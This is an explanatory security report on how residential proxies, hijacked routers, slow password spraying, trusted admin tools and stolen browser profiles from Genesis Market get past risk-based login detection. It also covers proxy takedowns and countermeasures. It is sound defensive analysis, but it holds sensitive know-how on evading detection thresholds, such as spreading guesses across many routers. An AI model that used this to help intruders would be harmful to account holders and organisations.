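Many exits are phones, computers and televisions with an ordinary-looking app. The proxy company pays app developers to build its software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code, into a game or utility. The app works as advertised but also relays strangers' traffic. IPIDEA, a Chinese company that ran one of the largest networks, paid developers for each download, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google found about 600 Android apps and 3,075 Windows programs that connected to IPIDEA's servers, with some of the Windows programs disguised as Windows Update. IPIDEA's operators also offered free VPNs that turned their users' devices into exits. Spur, a company that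 sells proxy detection, found that 2,058 of 6,038 LG and Samsung apps were selling IP addresses.

Other devices, including many cheap Android boxes for streaming television, are sold with proxy software already installed that makes them exits. On some boxes, the buyer must instead install the software before watching the pirated films and sports the boxes are sold for.

Criminals also break into home routers. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) describes malware that targeted about 1,200 models of routers and other equipment through known security flaws. Manufacturers no longer issue updates for some of these models, and owners often don't install the updates that exist.

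Finally, some people join willingly. They install an app that promises money for their "unused bandwidth", although they may not realise what strangers will do with their connection.

Even when someone has installed the software, the device's owner may not know about it. *Exit Signs* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) examined the software of 17 proxy companies and identified 3,900 addresses of servers that feed traffic to exits. Records from a large research and education network showed that devices at about 80% of its connected institutions communicated with these servers. The traffic rose and fell with the week and the academic term, so most exits were probably personal devices on campus. The network then helped to notify 72 educational institutions, and 47 replied. Some of the exit software had come bundled with other programs, and some had spread through synchronised browser profiles, which copy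 a user's settings and extensions from one computer to another.

### What the destination sees

A proxy company's customer can choose the exit's location and whether to keep the same exit or change it often. The customer's request goes through the company's gateway and then the exit to the bank or email service, and the reply returns by the same route. In IPIDEA's network, each device first contacted one server to get a list of others, then regularly checked those for traffic to relay. Google counted about 7,400 of these traffic-assigning servers.

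The bank sees only a connection from the exit's IP address. The location database returns the exit's area, the network number belongs to a home broadband company, and the address may have no record of abuse. All of this can be accurate for the device that delivered the request, but the detector treats it as describing the sender.

A proxy exit anywhere in the victim's country satisfies Microsoft's travel check. Okta's 20 km rule requires a nearby exit, but these are not scarce. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, counted 190,052 proxy addresses in Australia and New Zealand in one week, according to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*. That is roughly one for every 170 people, so a town of 10,000 would have nearly 60 if the addresses were spread like the population.

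For *Residential Proxy Detection*, Barnes and Vezich Tamayo enrolled their own connection as an exit in two bandwidth-sharing services, Honeygain and PacketStream, and recorded 69 hours of traffic to 3,419 addresses in 42 countries. Most of it went to shops and advertising companies, which suggests automated copying of web pages (scraping) and advertising fraud. The PacketStream traffic also included 346 connections to mail servers and 222 lookups of Microsoft's login page, which the researchers interpreted as possible attempts to steal passwords or log in. One connection over about three days is a small sample, but it shows that traffic from commercial scraping and possible account theft can pass through the same home connection.

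### Lawful uses and disputed consent

Residential proxies are legal in themselves. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* lists market research, price comparison, app testing and security research among their lawful uses. A shop that wants to check a competitor's prices in another country has to look like a customer there. According to heise online's *Google pulls millions of devices from IPIDEA residential proxy network*, operators also say the networks benefit privacy and freedom of expression, but Google found that most use was malicious.

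The companies differ in how carefully they screen their customers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Luminati, now called Bright Data, and Oxylabs hold video calls with all customers and forbid them to resell access. Shalit, a representative of one provider, told the site that every home user in its network "must actively opt in".

Checking customers does not establish where a proxy network's devices come from, because proxy companies buy capacity from each other. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that 46% of residential proxy addresses appear in several networks at once, based on continuous monitoring of more than 110 networks. A proxy company can ask its own users for consent, but it has no direct way to check how a supplier obtained its devices. IPinfo sells proxy detection, so it gains if customers think the problem is large, but the overlap it describes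 agrees with what other trackers saw after the 2026 takedowns.

### IPIDEA, January 2026

Google's threat researchers saw more than 550 groups of attackers use IPIDEA's exits in one week of January 2026. The groups used them to get into victims' online software and internal systems, and to try a few common passwords on many accounts (password spraying). Google took legal action against the domains used to control the devices and carry the traffic. It also set the built-in protection on certified Android devices to remove apps that contained IPIDEA's code.

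IPIDEA had advertised more than 6.1 million addresses updated daily. Such figures should be treated with caution, because the company claimed over a million proxies in Australia and New Zealand, while Brundage counted 50,902 of its addresses there in a week. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, estimates that the whole network has 9 to 11 million active proxies a day.

In reply, a spokesperson admitted to "relatively aggressive market expansion strategies" and to advertising on hacker forums, but said the company had explicitly opposed illegal conduct. The company also denied operating BadBox 2.0, a network of infected devices that Google had linked to it.

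The takedown cut IPIDEA's capacity by about 40%. According to Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*, attack sessions from home connections with technical traits linked to IPIDEA fell by 46% between December and February. Sessions from data centres rose over the same period, and GreyNoise thinks operators were replacing the lost home connections with rented servers. That switch would have helped defenders for a while, since data-centre addresses are much easier to distrust.

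However, IPinfo found about nine in ten of IPIDEA's addresses in rival networks at the same time, so many customers could reach the same homes through another company. IPIDEA began to buy capacity from competitors. Brundage told Krebs on Security that NetNut, IPIDEA's biggest rival, became much more popular after the takedown.

### SocksEscort, March 2026

SocksEscort was far smaller and depended on hacked routers. An infected router opened a connection to one of the service's relay servers, and customers sent their traffic through that server and then out through the router.

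According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware and Defrauded Thousands*, the service had offered about 369,000 different IP addresses since 2020. The FBI gives the same number as a count of devices, but a broadband company may give one router several addresses over the years. In February 2026 the service listed about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States.

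Customers of SocksEscort used rented home connections to hide their location while taking over bank and cryptocurrency accounts. One victim in New York lost $1 million in cryptocurrency, and a manufacturer in Pennsylvania lost $700,000. The Justice Department does not report which login checks the thieves passed, so these cases do not prove that the thefts depended on a local address.

Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* reports that an international operation seized 34 domains and 23 servers and disconnected the infected routers from the service. On some models, disconnection did not remove the malware, which had replaced the built-in software and disabled updates. The FBI considers these routers essentially infected for good. Neither agency reported where the customers went. The service was selling access to only about 8,000 routers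 at the end, so the larger networks could easily have supplied as many connections.

### NetNut, July 2026

NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company. Security firms linked it to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, including smart televisions and streaming boxes. Google (2026) observed 316 clusters of attackers on suspected NetNut exit nodes during one week in June. On July 2, the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, and Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices. Alarum had earlier disputed that NetNut was a botnet and reserved the right to sue over reports that damaged its reputation, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

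The best measurement of a takedown's effect on proxy supply is Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown*. The firm had been sending about two million requests an hour through NetNut and recording the exit addresses. Before the seizure, it saw about 1.2 million addresses an hour. Over some 60 hours, that number fell by 99.9%, and it did not recover.

Layer3 Intel looked for NetNut's addresses in other proxy networks during the following 14 days. Home IP addresses are constantly reassigned, so many would have disappeared even without a takedown. To allow for this, the firm repeated the analysis with a cut-off of June 4, when nothing had happened to the network.

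| Last seen on NetNut before the cut-off | Found elsewhere, June comparison | Found elsewhere, after the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days | 37.1% | 35.2% |

NetNut used nearly 33 million addresses in its last month. At the June rates, about 17.96 million of them should have appeared elsewhere, and 16.90 million did. The takedown therefore removed about 1.06 million addresses from the market, or 3% of the total. Google's statement that NetNut's operator lost millions of devices can also be true, since someone else could still be using those devices.

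After the seizure, more than a quarter of the 33 million addresses were available through Bright Data, which was advertising itself as an alternative to NetNut. The overlap is awkward for a company that promises consent, but the figures probably overstate how many devices the networks share, because several devices can use the same address. Two devices in one home may belong to different networks, and carrier-grade NAT can put one household's hijacked television behind the same address as a neighbour's willingly enrolled phone.

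Layer3 Intel also argues that Google attacks the networks people use to scrape its search results and spares those that stop. Its main evidence is that Bright Data stopped routing traffic to Google through home connections at around the same time, but this timing is not enough to establish a motive.

### XCPE, November 2026

In the last of the four actions, Google and its partners targeted a manufacturer. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes a backdoor in more than 1.3 million television boxes to Videostrong Technology, the Chinese company that made many of them. Videostrong sold access to criminal groups, which installed their own software on the boxes, including programs that enrolled the boxes in residential proxy networks.

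Google requires Android manufacturers to pass security tests. Videostrong evaded them by loading the malicious software when the owner first switched on the box. Google says it has since fixed this weakness. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the malware's main component reinstalls itself from a protected part of the box's storage after a restart, so deleting the app does not remove it. Google therefore targeted the servers that sent the boxes instructions. It also barred Videostrong from making certified Android devices.

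Google expects that shutting down the criminal groups' own servers will cut off at least 10 million more devices, which those groups had reached by other means. This forecast is about control over devices, but judging by the NetNut figures, far fewer addresses could leave the market, particularly if the boxes carry software from several proxy companies.

Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) lists the proxy companies whose SDKs the infected boxes routinely downloaded, including NetNut and the Oxylabs-owned Honeygain. Oxylabs did not respond to the site's request for comment. The presence of an SDK does not show that its maker knew how it got there, but it means that a network with paid volunteers can also include homes whose owners never agreed to take part.

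### How much attack traffic comes from homes

The takedowns show the size of individual networks but not the share of attacks that come through home connections. The most widely quoted figures on this share are from GreyNoise (2026), which runs sensors in more than 80 countries and sells the data to security teams. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it recorded 4.02 billion malicious sessions from 5.72 million addresses. Home connections made up 39% of the addresses but only 22% of the sessions.

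Even the 39% is probably too high. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* checks supposed home addresses against independent data and finds that only 42% were residential endpoints. Including compromised equipment of the kind that providers install at customers' premises raises the share to 62%. The other 38% were misclassified servers or scanners. If the same error rate applied to all the supposed home addresses, homes would account for about 24% of the attacking addresses instead of 39%.

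GreyNoise found that 78% of the home addresses appeared at most twice across its sensors, and inferred that they disappeared before any reputation feed could list them. This is the basis for its best-known claim, that 78% of the addresses are invisible to these feeds, which are lists of bad addresses that security companies distribute. The inference is plausible, but GreyNoise did not check it by looking the addresses up in the feeds.

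The count is also doubtful. If 22% of 4.02 billion sessions came from 39% of 5.72 million addresses, each home address would have averaged about 400 sessions, but GreyNoise puts the average below three. The low figure may come from the sample of 30,000 sessions in which the firm checked address types. Most addresses would appear only once or twice in a sample that small, however active they were. But GreyNoise presents the 78% as a finding about its entire sensor network, and if so, the low average needs another explanation.

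In contrast, a 2020 study by Choi and colleagues, cited by Barnes and Vezich Tamayo, found 86% of 6.4 million residential proxy addresses on lists of known threats. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because an address can be listed after the thief has stopped using it, while a login service needs to know about it at the time of the login. The LinkedIn score relied on reputation to catch thieves who copied the victim's browser, so even a few days' delay in listing new proxy exits could matter a great deal.

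GreyNoise also found that attack traffic from addresses in India fell by 34% between its daytime peak and its overnight low, while traffic from servers varied by less than 3%. The sources in India were mostly home computers infected with worms (malware that spreads by itself), not commercial proxies. GreyNoise thinks the most likely reason for the drop is that people switch off their computers at night, but says that changes of address or habits of use could also explain it. The campus exits in van Rijswijk-Deij's study followed a similar human schedule. Where exits are online mainly when their owners are awake, rented connections will tend to be available at hours that a login detector treats as normal.

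GreyNoise's data covers only unsolicited traffic to equipment on the edge of company networks. Most of this traffic was scanning, and only 0.1% of home sessions carried code to exploit a flaw, compared with 1.0% of sessions from hosting companies. An attacker who logs in once to a victim's email account with the correct password would not appear in this data. The study is good evidence that attackers have access to many home connections, but it does not measure how often they use them to get past a login check.

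### Detection by delay

An attacker who connects through a proxy appears to be at the proxy's address, but the traffic still has to travel between the attacker and the proxy. Several research groups have used this extra travel time to detect proxies.

A secure web connection begins with two exchanges. The first opens the connection, using a protocol called TCP, and the second sets up encryption, using one called TLS. The exit can answer the first exchange itself. It usually cannot answer the second, because the encryption runs all the way from the customer to the destination and the exit only passes it along. The destination times both replies and subtracts:

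gap = TLS round trip − TCP round trip

Suppose a round trip between a bank's server and a home in Manchester takes 10 milliseconds (ms). If the person logging in is in that home, both replies take about 10 ms and the gap is close to zero. If the person is in Sydney and the home is only an exit, the first reply still takes 10 ms, but the second requires a further round trip to Sydney, which might add 250 ms. The gap is then about 250 ms, even though the IP address is the same in both cases.

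Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues turned this into a detector called BADPASS in 2022, with a threshold of 50 ms. In a test of several commercial proxy companies over several months, they reported very low rates of false alarms and missed proxies. Ramesh and colleagues built a related system, CalcuLatency, which compares how long a reply takes from the user's application and from the network underneath. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) reports that the difference was typically under 50 ms on direct connections and larger through a proxy. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) likewise describes the difference between the TCP and TLS times as often large enough to identify residential proxies.

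Barnes and Vezich Tamayo repeated the BADPASS test with connections bought from IPRoyal, a proxy company. They set up servers in five places and made between 623 and 977 connections of each kind to each server.

| Server | Median gap, direct | Median gap, through the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 3.8 ms | 249 ms |
| South Carolina | 4.0 ms | 262 ms |
| Netherlands | 3.8 ms | 246 ms |
| Tokyo | 4.1 ms | 265 ms |
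| São Paulo | 4.5 ms | 263 ms |

The gap barely changed with the server's location, which fits the theory that the extra delay arises between the customer and the exit.

The test may still flag many genuine users, even with medians this far apart. In a second experiment by the same team, with a server in South Carolina and a client at Stanford, the median gap for direct connections was only 5.6 ms, yet 12.4% of them exceeded the 50 ms threshold. At that rate, a service with a million genuine logins would flag 124,000 of them. The figure comes from one client, and Chiapponi and colleagues found far fewer false alarms, so it may not be typical. Still, it suggests that a service should test the threshold on its own customers before it locks anyone out.

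The method also depends on distance, so a thief in the same region as the exit may produce only a small gap, unless the proxy company's gateway adds a detour. A genuine customer who uses a proxy for privacy can produce a large gap. Barnes and Vezich Tamayo showed in a simulated network that proxy companies could mask most of the signal.

After the Telenor replay, Wiefling and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, a single round-trip time. They wanted to know whether a service could store it instead of the IP address, which would reveal less about the user. A distant thief behind a local proxy exit would have a longer round-trip time, provided that the message went all the way to the thief's device. But a single delay also depends on the quality of the connection, so a customer who switches from home fibre to a weak mobile signal could appear farther away without having travelled. BADPASS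 removes much of this problem by subtracting one delay from another.

### Lists of exits and the households on them

A service can also buy a list of current exits. IPinfo and Layer3 Intel compile theirs by watching the proxy networks directly, so they don't have to wait for someone to report an attack. Internet providers can find exits, as van Rijswijk-Deij did, by looking for devices that connect to the proxy companies' servers. The provider can then tell the device's owner.

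Such lists go out of date quickly. In Layer3 Intel's June comparison, 86% of addresses last seen on NetNut one or two days earlier turned up in another proxy network within two weeks, but only 37% of those last seen 14 to 30 days earlier did. Some of the missing devices were probably switched off. In other cases the internet provider will have given the address to a different household, which is then listed until the address is deleted.

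According to Layer3 Intel, Google Search has begun to show puzzles to visitors from known proxy exits if their browser has no cookies or history. A resident who uses the same browser every day avoids the puzzles, but a resident with a new laptop or a private browsing window gets them, as a scraper does. Google warns that owners of hijacked devices may have their legitimate traffic flagged as suspicious or blocked.

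If a bank applies the same rule, a family with an infected television box can face login challenges even from home, because its address now has a record of other people's traffic. Unplugging the box may not help at once, since the address stays suspect until the list is updated or the internet provider assigns the family a new one.

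## State hackers who worked slowly through home routers

Like thieves who rent home connections, Russian and Chinese state hackers have exploited detectors' assumptions about location. They have also exploited assumptions about how many failed logins an attack produces, what hours intruders keep and which programs are safe to ignore.

### Midnight Blizzard's intrusion into Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group began attacking Microsoft's systems in late November 2023. Microsoft (2024) reported that its security team noticed the attack on January 12, six or seven weeks later.

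The hackers started with password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. Microsoft says they chose a limited number of accounts and made few attempts, to avoid being blocked for repeated failures. They also sent the attempts through residential proxies, whose addresses changed too often for a list of known bad addresses to help much.

One of the guessed passwords worked on an old account in a test tenant (a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that ran no live services). The account did not require a second factor, so the password was enough. The login may not have looked unusual, because a test account may have no usual city, device or working day to compare a login with. Microsoft's check for unfamiliar sign-ins can also return to learning mode after a long period of inactivity. Microsoft did not report how often anyone used the account or whether the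 login raised an alert.

Inside the test tenant, the hackers found an old test application with high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets an application reach data with permissions someone has granted it. The hackers took over this application, created several more, and set up a new user account to approve them. Then they used the old application to give the new ones access to staff mailboxes.

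From this point, checks on human logins were largely irrelevant, because applications sign in with their own credentials and don't follow a person's travel or working hours. Microsoft has an alert for unusual application sign-ins, but a new application has no sign-in history to compare against. Creating the applications and granting them mailbox access were stronger signals, because few applications need to read everyone's email. Microsoft now points customers to rules that flag such grants.

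The hackers read a very small percentage of Microsoft's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. At first they were looking for what the company knew about their own group, Midnight Blizzard. Some legitimate programs, such as video-conferencing systems, also access mailboxes, so automated access was not suspicious in itself. Investigators found the intrusion by checking records of mailbox access against what they knew of the group's methods.

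The attack continued after it was detected. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails and had reached some source code and internal systems. The group had also increased some of its activity, including password spraying, as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

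Microsoft says that if it set up the test tenant today, its policies would require a second factor. It also advises companies to review which applications have powerful permissions and remove those that nobody needs. Either measure could have stopped the intrusion without anyone having to judge whether a login looked normal.

Microsoft also argues that residential proxies generally make its login alerts more likely to fire, because attackers cannot fully control how their locations and IP addresses vary. This is plausible for an employee with a steady routine whose account suddenly connects from a dozen towns. But Microsoft says it discovered the intrusion through the mailbox records, and it does not mention any login alert that caught the intruders.

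### Why a count of failures misses password spraying

Attackers have used a network of hacked home and small-office routers, most of them made by TP-Link, to spray passwords slowly while still reaching many accounts. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks*, from October 2024, calls the network CovertNetwork-1658. Microsoft believes that someone in China runs it and that several Chinese groups use the passwords it finds.

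On average, about 8,000 devices were active at a time, and about 20% of them were spraying passwords. In about 80% of cases, the network made only one attempt per account per day.

Suppose a company raises an alert when one account or one IP address produces five failed logins in an hour. The limit allows for employees who have just changed their password and keep typing the old one. The company has 10,000 accounts, and the hackers try each once a day, spreading the attempts evenly over the day and over 1,600 routers. Each router then makes 6.25 attempts a day (10,000 / 1,600), or about one every four hours.

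| What the company counts | Failed attempts per hour, on average |
|---|---|
| Failures on one account | 0.04 |
| Failures from one address | 0.26 |
| Failures across the whole company | 417 |

No account or address reaches five, so the rule never raises an alert. Even if the hackers used only 100 routers against this company, each would make about 4.2 attempts an hour. If one employee in 1,000 uses the password guessed that day, the hackers still gain ten accounts.

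Lowering the limit to one failure would catch the spray, but it would also flag everyone who mistypes a password. If 5% of employees mistyped theirs once on a working day, the company would get 500 false alerts.

A count across all accounts works much better. Those 500 mistakes, spread over eight working hours, come to about 63 an hour, with almost none at night. The spray adds 417 failures an hour around the clock, which raises the hourly total to nearly eight times its normal level during the day and from almost nothing to about 417 at night. The number of accounts with at least one failure rises from 500 a day to all 10,000.

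The total number of failed logins is less useful for detecting a smaller attack. If the hackers target only 50 accounts, as Midnight Blizzard's more selective approach suggests they might, daily failures rise from 500 to 550, which could easily happen on the first day after a holiday. The company would have to combine signals by counting the failed logins that come from an address new to the employee. Most genuine mistakes come from an address the employee has used before. If only 25 of the usual 500 come from a new one, the hackers' 50 attempts triple that number to 75.

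Microsoft confirms that monitoring for repeated failures on one account or from one address will not detect CovertNetwork-1658. It offers customers a search that groups failures by internet provider and reports any provider with failures on at least 100 accounts, from at least 25 addresses and five countries, within four hours. The spray in the example produces about 1,667 failures in that time, but the home routers use many different providers. If the failures are spread evenly across 20 providers, each has about 83, too few to reach the 100-account threshold. The search also finds nothing if all the routers are in the victim's own country. Counting failures across the whole company avoids both problems.

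The network's login attempts carried one of two browser descriptions, an old Internet Explorer or a particular version of Chrome, and Microsoft published both as search terms. Microsoft marked the Chrome description "Low fidelity", meaning a match is only weak evidence of an attack. Searching for these descriptions is signature detection, which stops working as soon as the operators change that line of text.

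The people who guessed a password were not always the people who used it. Storm-0940, a Chinese group, sometimes logged in with a password on the same day that the network obtained it. Microsoft takes this as evidence of a close working relationship between Storm-0940 and the network's operators. If Storm-0940 logs in from a different address, a rule that looks for failures followed by a success from one address will not link the guesses to the login.

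Security companies described the network publicly in July and August 2024, and its use then fell steeply. Microsoft thought the operators were acquiring new devices with different technical traits. Spraying in general has continued. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* describes a July 2026 campaign that made roughly 1.5 million attempts a day, rotating through about 12,800 addresses. That averages about 117 attempts per address a day, or just under five an hour, and any single victim would have seen only some of them.

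### Volt Typhoon and trusted tools

The Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon relied more on looking like an administrator than on guessing passwords. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory led by America's cyber defence agency, reports that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The American agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt these organisations in a crisis or war. In some networks, they found signs of access going back at least five years.

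The group typically enters through a security flaw in a router, firewall or VPN device. It then looks for an administrator's password and connects through the organisation's own VPN. A login check records a correct password on a service that staff use every day.

The hackers also appeared to be near their victims. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and its partners reported in 2023 that much of the traffic controlling the intrusions came from internet providers in the victim's own area. The hackers sent it through compromised home and office routers. They later used the KV Botnet, a network of infected Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates.

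The hackers may also have kept to their victims' working hours. CISA says that the group studied an organisation's staff, security measures and typical user behaviour before an attack, and that in some cases it may then have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to raise alerts. An absence of night-time logins could have other causes. But in one incident the intruders exported the record of successful logins, the same kind of record from which a detector learns its baseline. CISA interprets this as an interest in how people on the network log in.

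Once inside, the group rarely used malware. It relied mainly on programs that come with Windows or that the organisation's administrators had installed, a practice called living off the land. Antivirus software had few foreign files to find, and each command could have come from someone doing their job.

After obtaining working passwords, the group was mostly inactive, returning occasionally to check that its access still worked. In one organisation, it probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. Over nine months at a water utility, it moved between four servers, one of which was next to the systems that control physical equipment. The group also deleted selected logs.

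In a separate guide to such techniques, CISA (2024) and its partners explain why defenders miss them. Many organisations have no baseline of what their administrators normally do, so they cannot recognise unusual activity. If they start recording one after the intruders arrive, the baseline will include the intruders' activity as normal. Others have too many alerts to read, because automated maintenance programs and security scanners regularly do things that look suspicious.

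Exemptions make this worse. Security software makers may assume that built-in tools are safe, and administrators ask for exemptions so that their work is not blocked. CISA's red teams use the same techniques as the hackers, and defenders rarely detect them. The teams often find overly broad exemptions for PsExec, a tool for running commands on other computers. Whoever grants such an exemption trusts the program because of who normally uses it, but anyone who has taken over a suitable account can use it too.

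Both agencies' advisories still recommend checking for impossible travel, and the NSA's also recommends looking for logins outside working hours. These checks take little effort and can catch a careless operator. But finding nothing is weak evidence that Volt Typhoon is absent, because both advisories describe hackers who connect from nearby, and CISA's says they may work during office hours.

### What officials reported in 2025 and 2026

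In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference that the hackers had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time and "were not successful", according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*. She said the agencies had worked out how the group used legitimate passwords and had shown companies how to search for it. An FBI official added that publicity had forced Chinese hackers to abandon some of their methods.

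Dragos, which investigates attacks on industrial equipment, disagreed in early 2026. It found that Volt Typhoon had kept attacking American utilities through 2025 and had begun to interact directly with devices connected to industrial systems. Its chief executive, Rob Lee, said that there were compromised sites in America and other NATO countries that "we will never find", as The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports. China denies any involvement.

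Walter gave no figures, and Dragos earns money from such investigations. Finding the hackers at companies that searched for them is also weak evidence about companies that did not. Officials have said that any count of victims is probably too low. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported that CISA also says on a new web page that Chinese hackers have successfully placed malware and access points across critical infrastructure. The page links to an advisory on the campaign, so it may not rest on new evidence, but its statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hackers failed.

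*Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners in nine other countries, says that most hackers linked to China now use networks of hacked devices such as home routers. The hackers' traffic passes through several of these devices and usually leaves from one in the same region as the target. Several groups can share one network, and new devices keep replacing old ones.

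Microsoft reported in April 2026 that Forest Blizzard, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, had been changing the settings of home and office routers since at least August 2025 so that their requests for website addresses went to the hackers' servers. The changes affected more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices. In a few cases, the hackers then directed victims to a fake version of a service, where they could intercept email if the victim ignored a security warning.

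Midnight Blizzard itself has moved on to targeting travellers. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that part of the group had been interfering with Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues since early May, with AI supporting much of the work. Some guests saw a page that told them to enter a code on a genuine Microsoft login page. Entering the code logged the hackers in to the guest's account. Guests expect a hotel network to ask them to sign in, which may make the request more convincing.

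### What defenders recommend and what it costs

The most common recommendation is to require a second factor, so that a guessed password is not enough to log in. Microsoft advises companies to do this for all accounts, devices and locations, at all times. Unlike risk-based authentication, this policy doesn't exempt logins from a local address or at a familiar hour, but it also makes every employee do the extra step on ordinary days.

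It also leaves gaps. NCSC's *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access* (2024) notes that service accounts, which run programs, have no person to approve a login. These accounts often have extensive permissions, so the SVR has targeted them. It has also sent people repeated approval requests until they accepted one. The hotel attacks are harder to stop this way, because the victim completes a genuine login for the hackers.

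Removing old accounts gives attackers one less way in. The SVR has logged in to accounts of people who had left the organisations it targeted. After one incident, the victim made everyone reset their passwords, and the hackers got back in by logging in to inactive accounts and following the reset instructions. The NCSC recommends a process for managing accounts when staff join, move or leave, with regular reviews to find unused ones. The work is tedious, and people may still depend on an old account or application. Microsoft went ahead with bringing its own old systems up to current standards, although it warned that this would probably cause some disruption.

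The NCSC also suggests decoy service accounts that no real program uses. They largely avoid the base-rate problem, since there is almost no genuine activity to cause false alarms. However, they only work if attackers try to log in to one. If a company hides 20 decoys among 10,000 accounts, a spray against every account is certain to hit them, but a spray against 50 accounts chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of hitting any.

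For organisations at higher risk, the NCSC recommends that company VPNs accept connections only from approved addresses. This keeps out a hacked router nearby, but it can also lock out an employee whose internet provider has assigned a new address at home. The NCSC also proposes lists of approved places, which exclude fewer genuine users but also fewer hackers, since the hackers' traffic usually leaves from a device near the target, according to the same advisory. A certificate on each work computer is a better test, because a nearby router doesn't have one. But the company has to issue and replace the certificates, and an employee with a new laptop may be unable to connect until the company issues one for it.

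Defenders can also look for the proxy itself. CISA recommends gait, a free tool that records the delays in the TCP and TLS exchanges. BADPASS uses the same signal. CISA cautions that proxy traffic found with gait is not necessarily a sign of Volt Typhoon.

Comparing activity across accounts or over long periods requires detailed logs. The NSA acknowledges that these are costly and difficult to collect and analyse, and advises organisations that cannot log everything to start with systems that face the internet or handle logins. Some suppliers charge extra for detailed logs, and CISA notes that certain attacks are visible only in them. Microsoft made the type of log that exposed Midnight Blizzard available to a broader set of customers only in 2023. Lee told The Record that large electricity companies can afford such work and that several can already find and remove Volt Typhoon, but he expects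 that many water utilities will never do so.

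## Genesis Market and the sale of copied user profiles

Volt Typhoon studied an organisation's staff before trying to pass as one of them. From late 2016 until April 2023, ordinary criminals could instead buy copied user profiles from Genesis Market, an invitation-only website. Each profile contained the data a login service uses to recognise a particular person, copied from that person's infected computer. In early 2020, half of the profiles cost $5 or less.

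### How a service recognises a returning user

The login score tested at LinkedIn used only the IP address and a line of text describing the browser. A web page can also read the screen size, time zone, language and installed fonts. It can have the browser draw a hidden picture or generate a short sound, and the results differ slightly between devices. Together these characteristics make up a browser fingerprint. According to *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020), risk-based authentication may also compare keyboard layout, mouse movement and typing speed.

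A matching fingerprint lowers suspicion because few people share one and each user's changes slowly. *Guess Who ?* (2020), a large study of fingerprints as a login check, found that 90% of a browser's characteristics were the same after nearly six months. Suppose one in 10,000 logins across a service has a certain fingerprint, but 90% of one user's logins have it. In the LinkedIn formula, the term p(x) / p(x | u) is then 0.0001 / 0.9, which makes the login about 9,000 times less suspicious than if the fingerprint were equally common for everyone. But the formula assumes that a thief's fingerprint does not depend on the victim, so it lowers suspicion by the same factor for a thief who has copied the victim's fingerprint.

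A login that doesn't match the user's profile raises suspicion. *Uncovering Fingerprinting Networks* (2022) gives the example of a shop that asks for a code sent by email when a login comes from the Opera browser instead of the usual Firefox. The shop makes the same request whether the login comes from a thief or from a customer who has just installed Opera.

Services also use cookies, small pieces of text that a website stores in the browser and receives back with each later request. A device cookie marks a browser that has logged in before, so the service can skip the second factor next time. A session cookie shows that the user has already logged in, so the service doesn't ask for the password on every page.

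### What Genesis Market sold

Until early 2020, the market's operators collected profiles with a version of AZORult, a widely available infostealer (malware that copies passwords, cookies and other data from a computer). They then switched to malware of their own. Each profile could contain saved passwords, data typed into forms, cookies and fingerprints. Buyers could search profiles by country, by the websites for which they held stolen data, and by other properties.

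Buyers also received a modified browser that loaded the victim's cookies and presented the victim's fingerprint to every site it visited. It could send its traffic through a proxy of the buyer's choice, so that the location matched too. In a chat group linked to the market, one buyer claimed to have taken money from an American bank using a profile and a proxy in the right area. Campobasso and Allodi could not verify the claim.

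Researchers call this business model "impersonation as a service" because it removes most of the skilled work. A leaked password comes without a browser fingerprint, and a fake login page records the fingerprint only once. Malware that stays on the computer can send new passwords and browser details as they change. The median time between infection and a profile's latest update ranged from ten hours to four days, depending on the profile's age.

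### How the researchers measured the market

Campobasso and Allodi, of Eindhoven University of Technology, obtained 11 accounts on the market through invitations from members of criminal forums. They wrote a program to read the listings. It made only about 15 requests a minute at first, but the market still banned five of the accounts. The researchers then limited the program to about six hours of activity a day and made it browse more like a person. They used a pseudonym for the market in their paper to reduce the risk of retaliation, but identified it as Genesis in their slides for a 2023 talk, *Know Your Cybercriminal*.

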